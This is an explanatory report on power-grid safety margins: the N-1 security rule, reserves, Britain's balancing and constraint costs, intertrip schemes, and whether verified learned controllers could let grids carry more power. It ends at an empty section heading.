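# The cost of safety margins in running power grids, and whether verified controllers could shrink them

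## Why grids are run below their physical limits

An electricity grid connects generators to users through lines, cables and transformers, and generation must match demand from second to second. System operators, the organisations that run grids, keep them well within the equipment's physical limits so that a sudden failure in one place does not cause a blackout. The capacity they leave unused is a safety margin. Some of it is on power lines, and some is generating plant that runs below full output or stands idle for most of the year. Electricity users pay for nearly all of it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, has argued that controllers with mathematical proofs of safety would let grids carry more power. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the margins are for.

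### What limits a grid

Current heats the metal that carries it. An overhead line that gets too hot sags towards the trees and the ground, and at still higher temperatures it permanently loses strength. Engineers therefore give each line a continuous rating, the power it may carry indefinitely, and often a higher short-term rating, because metal takes minutes to warm up. Bell (2026) gives the example of a 20-minute rating in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) for the energy regulator Ofgem. With this rating, a flow above the continuous rating is in principle acceptable if the operator can bring it back down in less than 20 minutes.

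Voltage has to stay within a band around the equipment's design value. Heavy flows down a long line lower the voltage at the far end, and the network can deliver only a certain maximum of power to any area. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a slow collapse in which low voltage reduces consumption, and thermostats and automatic transformers then act to restore it. Demand passes the maximum and the voltage sinks further, sometimes over several minutes.

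The frequency of the alternating current is practically the same throughout a connected grid, nominally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when users take more power than generators supply, and rises when they take less. In Britain, automatic switches begin to cut off customers at 48.8 Hz. Generators may disconnect themselves below 47 Hz, and if they do, Bell thinks it is probably inevitable that the whole system will collapse.

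Hatziargyriou and colleagues define stability as a grid's ability to regain equilibrium after a disturbance with practically the whole system intact. Large spinning generators, for instance, have to turn in step with one another, and a short circuit can throw some of them out of step within seconds. On long lines, this can happen at power flows too low to overheat the metal. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics with much faster controls, so the standard classification now includes two more kinds of instability, one caused by electrical resonance and the other by the controls themselves.

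When equipment exceeds a limit, protective switches usually disconnect it before it is damaged. But when a line is disconnected, the power it was carrying moves at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect in turn. Large blackouts often grow this way, so operators worry less about the current flow on a line than about the flow it would carry just after something else failed.

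### Contingencies and the N-1 rule

A contingency is the sudden loss of equipment such as a line, transformer or generator. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single contingency on a list (N stands for everything in service). Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), operators test this by simulating each listed contingency. The grid is in a "normal state" only if it is within limits now and would remain so after any of these contingencies, once the operator had taken the available remedial actions. If those actions would not be enough for any one of the contingencies, the grid is in an "alert state", even if every flow and voltage is currently within limits.

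The rule varies more than its name suggests. *State of the art on reliability assessment in power systems* (Kjølle, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2014) found no common definition of it in the literature. Most of the nine European operators surveyed said they applied it strictly, but the majority also said they sometimes accepted worse consequences from a failure they thought improbable. The British standard also covers some larger losses, such as a fault that disconnects two circuits at once. It allows such a fault to cut off up to 1,500 MW of supply to users, or up to 300 MW in bad weather if the lower limit adds no significant economic cost.

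In principle, an engineer would assess risk by multiplying the probability of every possible disturbance by its impact and adding up the results. Bell regards that as extremely difficult for a grid the size of Britain's, and operators around the world instead follow security standards, which cover the events considered most credible. This is simpler, but *Electricity supply security* (Gjerde and Kjølle, 2017) points out that the N-1 rule takes no account of how probable each outage is. According to a figure that Bell cites, faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent in storms and other adverse weather as in normal weather. British operators may tighten security when the danger rises, but the basic requirement still applies on a calm day.

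Operators can comply in two ways. Preventive action changes the state of the grid before any fault, so that no response is needed afterwards. Corrective action is a planned response after the fault, carried out within the seconds or minutes that equipment can withstand an overload. The most common preventive tool is redispatch, in which the operator pays some generators to reduce output and others to increase it so that flows stay within network limits. For example, when the failure of one line out of a windy region would overload another, the operator pays a wind farm in that region to reduce output and a gas plant beyond the lines to increase it. The operator pays for every hour that the risk lasts, even though the fault rarely happens.

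### Reserves, inertia and spare capacity

Besides keeping flows within limits, the operator needs enough power available. Operating reserve is generation, storage or flexible demand that the operator keeps free to respond within seconds to hours. European law divides it by function: containment reserves stop the frequency from moving further, restoration reserves bring it back to normal, and replacement reserves free the restoration reserves for the next disturbance.

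Inertia slows changes in frequency during the moment before even fast reserve can act. It is the energy stored in spinning machines, measured in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). When a power station fails, the remaining machines slow down slightly and release some of this energy into the grid, without any instruction from a controller. In 2025 NESO proposed lowering its minimum from 120 GVA.s. Bell does not think inertia is indispensable, since "any store of energy will do" if it is large and fast enough, and batteries already do part of this work in Britain. However, a battery has to measure a change in frequency before it can respond.

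The planning reserve margin is the installed generating capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. A country that expects a peak of 100 GW and has 115 GW of plant has a margin of 15%. The margin serves adequacy, which Kjølle and colleagues define as the ability to meet customers' total needs at all times, allowing for planned and unplanned outages. They use "security" for the ability to withstand sudden disturbances. A grid can have plenty of adequacy but little security, or the reverse. The N-1 rule, fast reserves and inertia serve security.

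Operator precaution is the margin that operators add, by judgement or policy, beyond what the written security rules require. An engineer who distrusts a forecast may hold more reserve than the rules require, or keep a flow lower than they allow. According to Bell, the people who first wrote the British standard wanted to separate what the operator must do from what it may do, partly so that an inquiry after a blackout could tell whether the operator had complied. The prospect of such an inquiry probably makes operators more cautious, particularly as NESO recovers the cost of its actions from network users.

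Different people make these decisions at different times. Governments, regulators and planning bodies set the planning reserve margin years ahead, and regulators approve the security standards, including the N-1 rule. About a day ahead, the operator forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, buys much of its reserve, checks that enough inertia will be running and arranges the redispatch it can already foresee. Control-room engineers revise these plans until minutes before delivery, and they add most of the precaution that rests on individual judgement at this stage. In the first seconds after a fault, no one has time to make a decision, so the grid depends on inertia and automatic controls. The operator remains responsible for security throughout. In the European Union, regional coordinating centres make recommendations, but each transmission operator decides whether to follow them and remains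 responsible for its own area.

### What a margin insures against

A margin can allow for loss of equipment, forecast errors, errors in measurements or the grid model, failure of an automatic control, or slow human responses. Most margins cover more than one of these.

| Risk | Example | Margins that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of equipment | Lightning disconnects a line; a nuclear reactor shuts down | Room on lines under the N-1 rule; operating reserve; inertia; planning reserve margin |
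| Forecast error | Wind drops sooner than expected; a cold evening raises demand | Operating reserve; planning reserve margin; transfer capacity withheld from the market |
| Errors of measurement or of the grid model | A meter reports flow in the wrong direction; a simulation misrepresents a wind farm | Cautious assumptions in ratings and studies; operator precaution |
| Failure of an automatic control | A battery does not respond; a generator disconnects during a voltage dip that it should have survived | Extra reserve and inertia; preventive action where corrective action would have been cheaper; operator precaution |
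| Slowness of human response | Engineers need ten minutes to notice an overload and instruct a power station | Room between the continuous and short-term ratings of a line; operating reserve that acts automatically |

In North America, grid operators can hold back from sale some of the capacity on a route between areas, as a "transmission reliability margin". *MOD 008 1*, a standard from NERC, the body that writes the continent's reliability rules, allows this margin to include errors in the load forecast, unplanned outages of lines and generators, the short-term response of operators, and inertial response. Because one number can combine all these risks, someone who knows only the total cannot work out how much of it a better forecast or a faster controller would release.

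Margin held against equipment loss is especially easy to confuse with margin held against slow response. Two identical parallel lines, each with a continuous rating of 1,000 MW, could together carry 2,000 MW. If one fails, the other has to take the whole flow, so with preventive action alone the N-1 rule limits the pair to 1,000 MW. If each line also has a 20-minute rating of 1,200 MW, and the operator can reliably cut the flow by 200 MW within that time, the pair may carry 1,200 MW. Of the original 1,000 MW of unused capacity, 200 MW was therefore held because the response might be too slow, and the rest because a line might fail. Faster action could release some of the rest as well, since a line can bear a larger overload for a shorter time. But the power cut after a fault has to be replaced, which requires more reserve at the receiving end. Part of the margin therefore moves from the lines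 to the reserves, and the saving is smaller than the extra flow suggests.

The operator's measurements can also be wrong. One respondent to the consultations Bell reviewed reported that 2.8% of the power-flow meters on the British transmission network send NESO data with the sign reversed. Bell was unsure what effect these meters had had, but noted that any wrong estimate of the state of the grid might lead the operator to spend more than necessary or to break the security standard without knowing it. A margin helps prevent such a breach but not the unnecessary spending.

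The N-1 rule deals poorly with failures of automatic controls because it tests the loss of only one piece of equipment at a time. Failed control hardware or wrong settings have contributed to major incidents, including the British power cut of 9 August 2019. Bell observes that many installations may run similar software and so contain the same mistake. The rule does not test for fifty batteries malfunctioning together because of one such mistake. This matters for any proposal to put more of the grid under software control, however good the software is.

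### Resource costs, transfers and the value of lost load

Published figures for the cost of margins often combine resource costs with transfers of money. Suppose an operator holds a line 100 MW below what it could carry. For an hour, a wind farm behind the line produces 100 MW less than it could, and a gas plant beyond the line burns £8,000 of fuel to fill the gap. That £8,000 is a resource cost, because the fuel would have been saved if the wind farm had been free to run. If the gas plant charges £15,000 because it is the only one in the right place, the other £7,000 is a transfer from users to the plant's owner. The operator's accounts show the £15,000 total without separating the two.

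When a market pays all generators the same price, transfers from users to generators can be much larger than the cost of the extra fuel. If a requirement for more reserve means that a slightly more expensive plant sets the price, the price might rise by £2 per megawatt-hour. Users taking 30,000 MW would then pay £60,000 more in that hour, while the extra fuel may have cost a small fraction of that. The £60,000 matters to users, and over the years higher prices also change what people build and how much they consume. But a new controller that removed the whole £60,000 would make the country richer only by the value of the fuel it saved.

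A margin is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. The usual measure of harm is the value of lost load, the estimated cost to users of each megawatt-hour not supplied in a power cut. If a margin costs £1 million a year and prevents an average of 50 MWh of lost supply a year, it is justified when the value of lost load exceeds £20,000 per megawatt-hour. Both the value of lost load and the average loss prevented are uncertain. Bell explains that the value depends on what people are using the electricity for, whether they have an alternative and how long the cut lasts. The average is hard to estimate because the cuts that matter most are so rare. NESO's work on frequency measures harm by how far the frequency falls rather than in money, which Bell considers reasonable.

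### The question about verified controllers

A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, produced by training on data or simulations rather than written by an engineer. It may find cheaper settings for a grid than existing methods can, or find them faster. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no one has tested. The question is whether such proofs would justify operators in giving up some of their margin, and how much that would be worth. A proof could be directly relevant to margin that operators hold because they cannot trust an automatic response or because people react slowly, but it will not improve wind forecasts or prevent lightning from striking lines.

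## The N-1 rule and what it adds to the cost of supply

The N-1 rule raises the cost of supply whenever it keeps a cheap generator from serving users it could have reached through the intact grid. The added cost is the lowest cost of running the grid with the rule minus the lowest cost without it. Researchers have calculated this for small test networks. The evidence for real grids is less direct and comes from studies that compare one security rule with another, and from operators' bills, which are large and easy to misread.

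### The dispatch problem in symbols

Dispatch is the choice of how much each generator produces. Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada, in *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, write the problem as follows. A node is a point where lines, generators and users connect. At node i, the generator produces qᵢ, can produce at most Qᵢ and costs aᵢ per megawatt-hour, while users take dᵢ. The operator chooses the outputs that

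minimise Σ aᵢqᵢ

subject to:

- 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ (no generator exceeds its capacity)
- Σ qᵢ = Σ dᵢ (supply equals demand)
- −F ≤ H(q − d) ≤ F (the flow on every line stays within its rating F, in either direction)

The matrix H converts injections of power into line flows. Each entry gives the change in flow on one line when one more megawatt enters the grid at one node. Electricity spreads over all the available paths in proportions fixed by physics, so the operator cannot send power down a chosen line and can only change how much enters at each node. The formula is approximate because it leaves out voltage and losses.

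For the loss of lines, the N-1 rule adds one more condition:

- −Fᶜ ≤ Hᶜ(q − d) ≤ Fᶜ, for every listed contingency c

Hᶜ is the matrix for the grid with one line missing, and Fᶜ contains the ratings of the remaining lines. The outputs q are the same in all conditions, so a single schedule has to work for the intact grid and for every version with a line missing. This is purely preventive action. With corrective action, q could change after each fault, within the time that short-term ratings allow.

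The extra condition makes the problem much bigger. In a grid of m lines, each loss leaves m − 1 lines with a limit in each direction, so there are 2m(m − 1) additional limits, or almost two million for 1,000 lines. Most of them never affect the answer, and good methods exploit this. In *Preventive N-1 Security-Constrained Optimal Transmission Network Reconfiguration*, Cometa, Lorusso and colleagues studied a test network of 118 substations with 166 line contingencies, and let the operator open lines and rearrange substations as well as redispatch generators. A standard solver did not finish within an hour, but a method that began with no contingencies and added only those that caused problems took less than a minute.

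Their results also show that the cost of meeting N-1 depends on what the operator can do. With redispatch alone, generation on the 118-substation network cost $98,526 an hour. Adding switching reduced this to $98,106, a saving of 0.4%. On a 39-substation network, redispatch alone could not meet the rule without cutting off 3.72 MW of demand. Opening one line avoided the cut and reduced the cost of generation by 0.6%. Opening a line changes how the flow divides among the others and can relieve the one that would have overloaded. These savings come from better optimisation, with the N-1 rule still in force.

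### Two lines and a price gap

Two parallel lines rated at 1,000 MW each, as in the earlier example, can together carry 2,000 MW, but the N-1 rule limits them to 1,000 MW if operators rely on preventive action alone. Suppose they are the only link between a region of cheap generation and a city that uses 2,000 MW. Electricity costs £40 per megawatt-hour to generate in the region and £80 in the city. Without the rule, the region meets all the demand, and an hour's supply costs £80,000. With the rule, the region sends 1,000 MW, the city's own generators make the other 1,000 MW, and the hour costs £40,000 plus £80,000, or £120,000. The rule therefore adds £40,000 an hour, which is the £40 cost difference multiplied by the 1,000 MW that the rule keeps off the lines.

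The rule's cost depends on the city's demand. It would be zero at 1,000 MW, £20,000 at 1,500 MW, and £40,000 again at 3,000 MW. At 3,000 MW, though, it would be a smaller share of the total cost, because the city's generators would be making 1,000 MW even without the rule.

Hajiesmaili and colleagues call the ratio of the two total costs the "price of security". In the example it is £120,000 divided by £80,000, or 1.5. They proved that in a network of two nodes and two lines the ratio is highest in just this situation, when all the demand is in the expensive place and equals the most that the intact lines can carry. The maximum is

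a₂/a₁ − (a₂/a₁ − 1) × S/T

where a₁ and a₂ are the cheap and expensive generating costs, S is the flow that the rule allows and T is the flow that the intact lines could carry. With a₂ twice a₁ and S half of T, this gives 1.5. It has no upper limit. If the cheap region had wind farms with a running cost of £5, the ratio would be 8.5, although the rule would cost £75,000 an hour, less than twice as much as before. When cheap generation is nearly free, the ratio mostly measures how cheap it is. The money is a better guide.

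The two-line case probably also exaggerates the share of capacity that the rule withholds. The rule withholds half the joint capacity of the two lines, but it would withhold only a fifth with five identical lines of 400 MW, and in the example it would then cost £16,000 an hour. Real grids have many parallel paths, which lowers the share. But the lines are seldom identical, and a weak line beside a strong one can raise it, because the weak line may have to carry most of the flow when the strong one fails.

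### Estimates from test networks and a real market

Hajiesmaili and colleagues repeated the calculation on a five-node test network named after PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. They modified the network so that every line had a limit and a secure schedule always existed. With all demand on the expensive side, the rule added nothing to the cost up to a total load of 200 MW. The ratio then rose to a maximum of 1.47 at 400 MW and fell at higher loads. When they simplified the network in steps until it resembled the two-node case, the maximum rose to 1.75. The ratio also rose when more cheap generation was available, which suggests that the rule will become more expensive as more wind and solar farms are built far from users.

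The 47% increase is the worst case on a toy network, and a real grid spends most of its hours in milder conditions. Hajiesmaili and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier analysis of the operating costs due to security constraints, but there was a related study of a real market. In the doctoral thesis *Multiarea System Reliability*, Guler (2009) re-ran New England's day-ahead electricity market for representative days between July 2005 and June 2006, using the actual bids and the operator's own market software and changing only the security rule.

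New England's grid operator already went beyond N-1. It took preventive action against the loss of any single element, and it relied on corrective action for the loss of certain pairs of lines into Boston and parts of Connecticut. Guler compared this rule with plain N-1, which dropped the pairs, and with a stricter rule that required preventive action for the pairs too. The comparison used the market's surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what sellers asked.

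| Change from the rule in force | Average effect on surplus, July to early October 2005 | Average effect on surplus, early October 2005 to June 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pairs of lines (plain N-1) | +0.9% | +0.1% |
| Keep the pairs, but use preventive action for them | −2.1% | −0.6% |

Guler concluded that relaxing the rule was hardly worthwhile, particularly once demand responded to price. In October 2005 a buyer with about a quarter of New England's demand switched to entirely price-sensitive bids, and Guler attributes the smaller effects in the second period to this switch. That is plausible, but the first period also included the summer peak, when limits on flows into Boston restricted the market. Those limits did not always restrict it afterwards, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the buyer's switch from the effect of the season.

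The percentages may also make the amounts look smaller than they are. In a companion study of 160 peak hours, Guler valued demand that did not respond to price at $1,000 per megawatt-hour. If the table uses the same value, the surplus on each megawatt-hour was around $900, and 0.9% of that is about $8, which is noticeable beside generating costs of some tens of dollars. The ranking of the results is more certain than their size. In both periods, replacing corrective with preventive action lost more than dropping the pairs gained, so how an operator met the rule mattered more than how many faults were on the list. This is relevant to controllers because an operator has to trust an automatic response before relying on corrective action.

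Neither study estimates the power cuts that security prevents. Ríos, Kirschen and Allan (1999) tried to estimate them in *Computation of the Value of Security*. They modelled the 1996–97 transmission grid of England and Wales, with 700 nodes and 34,484 MW of demand. Their program simulated a single hour thousands of times, each time removing equipment at random, simulating any cascading failures and the operators' response, and pricing the lost supply.

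They then compared two schedules. The second had one more generating unit running at Didcot, in southern England, which raised the reserve from 2,342 MW to 2,843 MW. In average weather, the extra unit added about £600 to an hourly generating cost of £6.9 million and reduced the expected cost of interruptions by about £8,600. In bad weather across the south and east, the expected benefit was about £107,000. This figure is very uncertain, since the three samples behind it gave £29,000, £69,000 and £149,000.

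The results scatter because a major blackout occurred in about one in 17,000 trials and dominated the average when it did. One run of 47,628 trials, by chance, contained no major blackout and put the expected cost of interruptions at £26,900. Another run with the same schedule and weather put it at £62,600. Anyone who tried to value the N-1 rule would have the same difficulty.

Ríos and colleagues valued one extra generator, not the N-1 rule itself. Valuing the rule properly for a country would need a full model of its grid, solved with and without the post-fault limits over a year of weather and demand. It would also need an estimate of the blackouts that would follow without the rule.

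### Weighing faults by probability and damage

In the two-line example, the rule costs £40,000 an hour whatever the weather. Suppose that, without it, the loss of one line would overload the other, and the city would lose 2,000 MW for two hours. If the value of lost load is £20,000 per megawatt-hour, the damage is £80 million. If each line fails once in 10,000 hours on average, this would happen about once in 5,000 hours, so the expected damage is £16,000 an hour, less than the rule costs. In a storm that made faults a hundred times as frequent, the expected damage would be £1.6 million an hour, far more than the rule costs. An operator who cared only about the average cost would load both lines fully in ordinary weather and reduce the load in storms.

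A probabilistic criterion does this calculation for every listed fault. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2013), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, give one version. Each contingency has a probability. So does each way in which the corrective action might turn out, and in the simplest case it either works or fails completely. The severity s is the damage to users in money. The operator chooses preventive and corrective actions together to

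minimise (cost of preventive action) + (expected cost of corrective action) + (expected value of s)

subject to P(s ≤ s*) ≥ 1 − ε

The second line limits disasters by allowing damage to exceed the threshold s* only with a small probability ε. Ordinary N-1 is a special case in which s* and ε are zero, expected damage drops out of the sum, and corrective action behaves as the operator assumes.

The attraction is that the operator would stop paying to guard against faults that are both improbable and mild. But the paper's worked example shows no such saving. It has three nodes, three generators and 100 MW of demand, and corrective action fails one time in five. An N-1 schedule that assumes corrective action will work costs €2,325 for the hour. If one particular line failed and the corrective action failed too, the other lines would overload and disconnect, leaving 87.5 MW of demand unserved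 and causing €34,250 of damage. When Karangelos and colleagues required the damage to stay below a cap of €14,000 in every case, the schedule cost €2,650, or 14% more. When they allowed a 1% probability of exceeding the cap, the result was the N-1 schedule again.

They report that the costlier schedule reduces expected damage from €14.7 to €9.3. The probabilities and damages they list for each fault match the first figure but give about €17 for the second, because the costlier schedule makes more use of a generator that fails twice as often as the others. The €9.3 figure therefore looks like a mistake. If so, the extra €325 bought a much better worst case but no improvement in the average. They also chose the value of lost load, €300 per megawatt-hour, arbitrarily, and a higher one would change the balance. The example does show that a probabilistic criterion can be stricter than N-1 as well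 as looser. It was stricter here because N-1 did not account for the chance that corrective action would fail.

Researchers have proposed such criteria since the 1970s, and the European research project GARPUR also worked on them, but operators have mostly kept their fixed lists. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, found that European operators still seldom used probabilities in short-term decisions and that North American security metrics remained deterministic. They also cite earlier work in which the probabilistic approach reduced risk, which is not the same as lowering cost.

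Karangelos and colleagues list four obstacles: poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who should bear the costs, and the difficulty of showing that society would gain. They illustrate the disputes over costs with two neighbouring areas run by separate operators. The first operator adopts the probabilistic criterion and counts only damage in its own area. After certain faults, its cheapest plan is to cut off users in the second area, although those users value their supply twice as highly. A single operator for both areas would have cut off users in the first area instead. Neighbours would therefore need to agree on a criterion and share information about the value of supply, which is harder than agreeing on a list of faults.

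Cremer and Strbac put more weight on habit, saying that operators see probabilistic criteria as complex and the results of the present rules as satisfactory. The operators' view has some merit. In the two-line example, dropping the rule in ordinary weather saves a net £24,000 an hour if each line fails once in 10,000 hours, but nothing if each fails once in 4,000 hours. Failure rates vary with the weather and the age of the equipment, and nobody measures them accurately for each line and hour.

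The flow limits in the dispatch formula apply to the state the grid settles into after a fault. Checking whether the grid survives the first seconds may require detailed simulations, which are too slow to run for every contingency in real time. According to Cremer and Strbac, most operators instead set more conservative limits on steady flows. Some of the capacity that operators appear to hold back for N-1 is therefore held back because the simulations take too long. Cremer and Strbac propose a trained classifier that predicts the simulation's result immediately, but it sometimes fails to flag a dangerous state, which is a much worse error than a false alarm.

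### Why the balancing bill is not the cost of the rule

Balancing costs are what a system operator spends to match supply with demand and keep the grid within its limits. In Britain they came to £2.7 billion in the financial year 2024–25, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*. Of this, £1.7 billion was for thermal constraints, where the operator redispatches generators to keep lines from carrying too much power. The volume was 13.5 TWh, so each megawatt-hour cost about £126. *UK constraint costs in 2026* (Cox, 2026) puts constraint costs at about £0.5 billion a year before 2020 and £1.8 billion in calendar year 2025. Cox works for EDF, an energy company with an interest in how the government reforms the market.

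The total rose again in 2025–26, to £3.09 billion, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). March 2026 was the most expensive month, at £373 million. Thermal constraints accounted for £287.5 million of that, voltage control for £15.3 million and maintaining inertia for only £0.4 million. Three-quarters of constraint costs arose in Scotland, which has many wind farms and comparatively little demand.

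ARIA uses the British balancing bill in its case for verified controllers. The N-1 rule is only one reason for the constraint costs in that bill, which arise whenever generators want to send more power than the operator will let the lines carry. Suppose wind farms have 3,500 MW to send to a distant city over lines rated at 1,000 MW each. The city can use all of it, and replacing a megawatt-hour of wind costs £40.

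| Lines in service | Flow under N-1 | Hourly bill under N-1 | Hourly bill without N-1 | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,000 MW | £60,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Two (one out for maintenance) | 1,000 MW | £100,000 | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Four (after a new line is built) | 3,000 MW | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |

With all three lines in service, the bill is £60,000. A third of that would remain if the operator abandoned the N-1 rule, because even the intact lines are too small to carry all the wind power, so the rule itself costs £40,000. When one line is out for maintenance, the bill rises to £100,000, but the cost of the rule stays the same. Attributing the whole £100,000 to N-1 would therefore overstate its cost by a factor of two and a half.

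The savings from building lines and from dropping the N-1 rule also overlap. Starting from three lines, building a fourth saves £40,000 an hour, and so does dropping the rule, but doing both saves only £60,000 because that is the whole bill. We therefore can't find N-1's share of the bill by subtracting what new lines are forecast to save. Such a forecast does show that much of the bill could be removed without dropping the rule.

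British figures are consistent with this. The system operator, NESO, attributed the rise in balancing costs in 2024–25 partly to planned outages in Scotland, where lines were out of service for upgrades while the wind was strong. The most expensive day of 2025–26 was 12 March, when very high winds coincided with numerous line outages in Scotland and balancing cost about £24.8 million. A week later, on the least windy day of the month, it cost £2.5 million. NESO estimates that better outage planning saved £329 million in March, almost as much as it spent on balancing that month.

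pv magazine reports a projection that constraint costs will be about £8 billion a year in 2030, of which faster network building could save up to £4 billion. The projection may be too high. Cox notes that the operator's main scenarios put constraint costs in 2025 at between £2.6 billion and £4.2 billion, well above the actual £1.8 billion. LCP Delta's *Reformed National Pricing Measures on GB Grid Constraint Costs* (2026) estimates that a combination of market reforms could cut constraint costs in 2030 by up to 60%. The measures that Cox mentions from that work are advance contracts for flexible capacity, fewer lines out of service and a larger role for small generators and batteries, none of which relaxes the N-1 rule.

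Fuel prices also affect the bill. In March 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised the price of gas, so replacing Scottish wind with English gas became more expensive even though the lines and the rule had not changed. On average, NESO paid generators £145 per megawatt-hour to increase output and £8 to reduce it. The bill records these payments, which include transfers as well as fuel costs.

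Totals from other countries are hard to compare with the British one. Germany, like Britain, has a single wholesale price for the whole country and pays generators for redispatch afterwards, but the organised markets in the United States set a separate price at each node that already accounts for many network limits. Congestion there appears mainly as price differences between nodes, and a total calculated from these differences can include large transfers from users to generators and holders of transmission rights.

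Britain spent £1.7 billion on thermal constraints in 2024–25. That is roughly the most the operator could have saved that year by ignoring post-fault limits on line flows, before counting the cost of the extra blackouts. The actual saving would have been smaller, but the accounts do not show by how much. Over a longer period, the N-1 criterion also adds costs that do not appear in any balancing bill because, as Karangelos and colleagues point out, it governs how companies expand and maintain the network. Users pay network charges for the lines that companies build to satisfy it, whether or not the operator ever has to redispatch a generator.

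## Automatic action after a fault, and line ratings that follow the weather

Operators have two established ways to load lines more heavily without breaking the N-1 rule. They can replace preventive action with corrective action, changing generation only after a fault happens. They can also base a line's rating on the actual weather instead of a cautious assumption. Neither method needs a learned controller, so any savings from them do not count towards the value of one.

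### From fault to restored flow

Take again the two parallel lines with continuous ratings of 1,000 MW each, and suppose that each can also carry 1,300 MW for ten minutes. If the operator can dependably cut the flow by 300 MW within that time, 1,300 MW can flow beforehand. An intertrip is an automatic scheme that does this by disconnecting generators when a particular line fails. NESO's *Constraint Management Intertrip Service (CMIS) Scotland* (2026) sets out how a new British scheme will work. Applied to the two lines, the sequence is:

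1. The control room expects more power than the lines can securely carry. It arms 300 MW of wind farms, which means that they keep generating but will shut down automatically after a fault. Their owners receive a fee for each megawatt-hour they produce while armed.
2. Lightning disconnects one line, and the other now carries all 1,300 MW.
3. The scheme detects the fault and signals the wind farms to drop to zero. The target is 200 milliseconds where the grid's stability is at risk, and the limit is 10 seconds otherwise. The flow falls to 1,000 MW.
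4. The grid is now short of 300 MW, which reserve or a battery on the city's side has to supply.
5. The control room investigates the fault and adjusts other generators so that the grid could withstand another one.
6. When it is safe, the control room tells the wind farms to start again. A fixed fee covers the first 90 minutes of lost output, and after that NESO pays at the usual balancing prices.

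The extra 300 MW replaces city generation that costs £40 more per megawatt-hour, so it saves £12,000 an hour and reduces the hourly cost of the N-1 rule from £40,000 to £28,000. Arming fees and the cost of the extra reserve offset part of this saving.

The fourth step also limits how much generation an operator can arm. NESO will not arm more than the largest sudden loss the system is prepared for, because the intertrip itself causes a loss of the armed generation. It is inviting wind farms to take part partly to preserve inertia, which would fall if the scheme disconnected large spinning generators.

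### The price of a response that fails

If the wind farms don't respond, the remaining line overheats or disconnects, and the fault may spread. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the lines are congested for 2,000 hours a year, and one of them fails during those hours once in five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. Suppose also that a failed response always causes a blackout costing £1 billion. If p is the probability that the response fails when needed, then

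annual saving = 2,000 × £12,000 = £24 million

expected annual damage = 0.2 × p × £1 billion = £200 million × p

A failure rate of 1% costs £2 million a year, leaving a net gain of £22 million. The scheme breaks even at a failure rate of 12%, which is £24 million divided by £200 million. So most of the value comes from having a reasonably dependable scheme, and raising its reliability from 99% to 100% would add at most £2 million a year.

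The break-even rate depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Fees and extra reserve cost £8 million a year | 8% |
| Faults are twice as frequent, as in the earlier example | 6% |
| The blackout costs £5 billion | 2.4% |
| All three changes together | 0.8% |

With all three changes, a scheme that fails 1% of the time loses money. An operator may also care about how often blackouts happen, as well as the average gain or loss. At a 1% failure rate, one pair of lines would cause a blackout about once in 500 years, so a country with fifty such pairs would have one about every ten years.

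Waiting for faults would take too long to establish the failure rate. An engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, which would take 1,500 years at 0.2 faults a year. Test signals can provide trials much faster, but they exercise only the parts under test and don't reproduce a storm that brings down a line and damages the communication link at the same time.

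Karangelos and Wehenkel, in *Post-contingency corrective control failure*, tried to work around the lack of data by simulating every hour of a year on a standard test network, at four levels of demand and with all line ratings reduced by 20%. For each hour, they found the cheapest schedule under each of three rules. The table gives the average hourly cost.

| Annual peak demand | No N-1 rule | N-1 with preventive action only | N-1 with corrective action allowed |
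|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 MW | $10,100 | $12,720 | $12,130 |
| 2,600 MW | $11,840 | $14,960 | $13,940 |
| 2,800 MW | $13,930 | $19,480 | $15,970 |
| 3,000 MW | $16,500 | $28,510 | $18,420 |

Corrective action removed about 23% of the cost of the N-1 rule at the lowest demand and 84% at the highest. At high demand, though, preventive action alone often could not satisfy the rule without cutting off users in advance, and the model prices those cuts at the value of lost load. The results at lower demand are therefore probably a better guide to a grid that normally meets the rule without cutting anyone off.

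They then estimated the damage if corrective action failed every time. The expected damage came to about $500 an hour at all four demand levels, which was less than the average saving even at the lowest demand. It would have exceeded the saving in about a third of hours. If corrective action failed only about 1% of the time, the expected damage would have cancelled the saving in fewer than 2% of hours.

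This is much more favourable than the two-line calculation, mainly because the assumed damage is milder. In the simulation, the overloaded lines disconnect and the operator sheds the smallest possible amount of demand for one hour. There is no further cascade, so a £1 billion blackout can't happen. Karangelos and Wehenkel call this a best-case view of the damage.

They also estimated the risk that corrective action itself adds, assuming that a response consists of several elementary operations, such as opening a switch or changing one generator's output, and fails completely if any one of them fails. If each operation failed about 0.8% of the time, corrective action would add as much risk as the simultaneous failures that the N-1 rule leaves uncovered. The true threshold is probably lower, because they combined a best-case estimate of the damage from a failed response with a worst-case estimate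 of the risk from simultaneous failures. A response that needs ten operations, each with a 1% failure rate, fails nearly 10% of the time. This is a good reason to prefer disconnecting two large wind farms over coordinating fifty small batteries, unless the batteries can cover for one another.

### Schemes in service and under construction

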